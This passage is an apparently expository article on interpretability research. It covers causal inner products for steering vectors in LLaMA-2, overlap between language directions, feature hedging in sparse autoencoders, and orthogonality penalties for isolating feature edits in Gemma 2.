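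Suppose the word vectors are (−2, −1) for "king", (0, −1) for "queen", (0, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". Changing the gender from masculine to feminine adds (2, 0) in both languages, and changing the language from English to French adds (2, 2) for both genders. Adding the gender direction, (1, 0), to λ(x) to steer towards feminine words raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 2. Adding (1, −1) instead still raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 but leaves the log-odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

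Ordinary angles between word vectors do not reveal the right steering vector. We could shear all the word vectors and apply the opposite change to the context vectors without affecting any probability, so training does not determine the angles. Park and colleagues therefore look for a different way of measuring angles, called a causal inner product, in which separable concepts are always perpendicular. Their formula is

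⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors, counting every word in the vocabulary once. In the example, Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns the gender direction (1, 0) into (1, −1), the steering vector that worked.

The formula assumes more than separability. If we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, ignoring how often each word occurs in text, its values on two separable concepts must be independent, or at least uncorrelated. This assumption can fail because a vocabulary, like text, can be unbalanced. Suppose 40% of its words are masculine and English, 40% are feminine and French, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The concepts are separable because every combination exists, but the formula gives their directions a cosine of −0.6 rather than 0. A steering vector for feminine words calculated with this formula would also push the model towards English, with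 60% of the strength.

Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". All but one had a consistent direction, and most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Some exceptions made sense. For example, the direction for capital letters overlapped with those for several language contrasts, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

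Steering also worked as predicted in the examples tested. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely and removed "king" from the top five. In a similar test, adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

The method needs pairs of single words that differ in only one concept. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that no such pair exists for truthfulness, since no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even "king" and "queen" are ambiguous, because they differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender. Nguyen and Leng instead average the differences between activations for contrasting prompts.

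### Where languages overlap

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to concepts that are harder to separate. They estimated a direction for each of the 28 pairs among four Germanic and four Romance languages, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Contrasts that share a language cannot vary freely, so they should overlap somewhat. If the directions for each language were perpendicular to one another and equal in length, English–French and English–Spanish would have a cosine of 0.5.

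The more informative failures involved related languages. The direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French from Spanish text, although neither language was used to define it. Directions were also less consistent for closely related pairs, such as Dutch and Swedish, than for English and French. German contrasts overlapped with the direction for capital letters, as in the earlier study.

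Marinov and colleagues warn that nearly perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separability, because vectors rescaled by their covariance can be nearly perpendicular by chance. In a space with 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The researchers therefore relied on the pairs that were not nearly perpendicular, which followed known relationships between languages and so are unlikely to be noise.

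Adding a language direction to the activations changed the odds of individual words as expected, but gave little control over the text the models then generated. The single-word test is therefore not enough to show that a direction is useful for steering.

### Correlated features in sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far start with a named concept. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers hope each entry will match one feature, which they can then remove or change.

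Correlation between features can keep an autoencoder's entries from matching individual features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with only one entry on activations that contained two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the entry matched the more common one. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the first's occurrences, the entry also included the second feature at about a quarter of the first's strength.

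The mixture appears because it reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose 30% of activations contain only the first feature and 10% contain both, each with strength 1. An entry that points exactly along the first feature misses the second, so the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the entry by 17 degrees towards the second feature reduces the error to 0.07. A stronger penalty on activity doesn't help, since the tilted entry is active on the same inputs as the untilted one.

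This can also happen when the features are not nested. When the second feature was more likely in the presence of the first, the entry again mixed them unless the penalty on activity was high enough. When the second feature was less likely, the entry included a negative amount of it, and raising the penalty made no difference. In both cases, an autoencoder with two entries learned the correct features, so the mixing results from correlation combined with a dictionary that is too small.

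The number of entries active at once also affects how well an autoencoder recovers correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested an autoencoder on correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. With 11 entries active at a time, the autoencoder recovered the features exactly. With 18, it still learned many of them correctly, but with 5, every entry was affected.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured the mixing indirectly. They added 64 entries to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked whether the old entries had shrunk in the directions of the new ones. They subtracted the shrinkage in random directions, so a score above zero indicates mixing. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the score was much higher for dictionaries with 4,096 entries or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536. In one case, a new entry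 responded to style sheets in web pages. The old entry that shrank most in its direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

A larger dictionary reduces this mixing but worsens another problem. An entry for American cities may not activate for New York and Detroit because each has its own entry, which has absorbed the general feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that an inactive entry does not show that the information is absent. Deleting a mixed entry therefore erases part of another concept as well, and deleting the entry for American cities leaves "American city" intact whenever the text mentions New York.

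Theory suggests that autoencoders can separate some correlated features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a version of its recovery theorem for nested features and predicts that large enough autoencoders will find both the general feature and the specific one. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. This is another case of a missing combination, since no activation shows either feature without the other.

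### Perpendicular directions and independent activations

In language models, correlated activity often goes with overlapping directions. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes the strong overlap between dictionary entries to correlations in context. But either can occur without the other, because the angle between two directions depends only on the network. The unconnected duck and shadow tracks could use perpendicular directions and still be correlated. In the layer whose units hold d + s and s, the directions are not perpendicular even if ducks and shadows are independent.

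Each property protects against a different error. With four ducks and two shadows, this layer has activations of 6 and 2. The usual method of erasing the duck direction removes everything along it, which changes the activations to 0 and 2. Later layers count ducks by subtracting the second activation from the first, so they get two shadows and minus two ducks. If the directions were perpendicular, the duck count would be zero, but someone could still guess from the shadows that the picture had contained ducks.

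Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to make interventions more isolated by making directions more nearly perpendicular. They trained a sparse autoencoder with an extra penalty,

λ Σ_{j<k} (f_j · f_k)²,

where f_j is the direction of entry j, scaled to length 1. They then fixed these directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and retrained the language model around it on mathematics problems. The method therefore builds more separable modules into a model instead of finding those it already has.

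Their theorem concerns a simplified model that reads each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. It limits the average squared error in the output after someone changes one feature by δ:

error ≤ ½‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²).

Here, d is the number of features, μ is the average squared cosine between two of their directions, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the features' values can be amplified on their way to the output. K is the number of active features, and σ² is the variance of their values. The Kσ² term covers errors that exist before the intervention, and the δ² term covers errors that the intervention adds.

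This form of the bound assumes that the active features are selected at random and that their values are independent with mean zero. Correlated features can violate both assumptions. Suppose a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the directions of each of two other features, whose values have mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error in reading the first feature is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 if the other two are independent, but 0.36 if they are always equal. The δ² term needs neither assumption, since raising one of the two by 1 shifts the reading by 0.3 in either case.

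The penalty cannot remove the overlap completely, because 65,536 directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A standard lower bound puts their typical cosine at 0.02 or more. Each overlap can be this small, but (d − 1)μ, the sum of the squared cosines with all the other features, is still at least 27. The autoencoder avoids most of this interference by keeping only the 20 strongest features. With the strictest penalty, it also used about a third fewer features than with no penalty.

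To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for male first names and replaced one name's feature with another's while the model solved word problems. They tested every ordered pair of names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems was about the same.

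The researchers also measured how much else the swap changed. The next table shows the share of the original answer that remained in the same order, and the difference in how often features were active before and after the swap, where 0 means no difference.

| Penalty λ | Original answer preserved | Difference in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
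| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty gave the best results, but the improvement was small, and the two milder penalties did worse than no penalty. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the new name to appear rather than from protecting the rest of the answer. Swapping animals gave a smaller gain in correct insertions, from 90.6% to 93.4%, while accuracy on the problems rose from 62.8% to 72.5%. In a second model, Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often.

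Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the name in these problems doesn't affect the answer. The experiment shows that the model can change a name without disrupting the arithmetic, but many useful edits involve concepts that other computations depend on. For example, in a problem about counting the legs of the animals in a barn, replacing the horses with hens should change the answer too.
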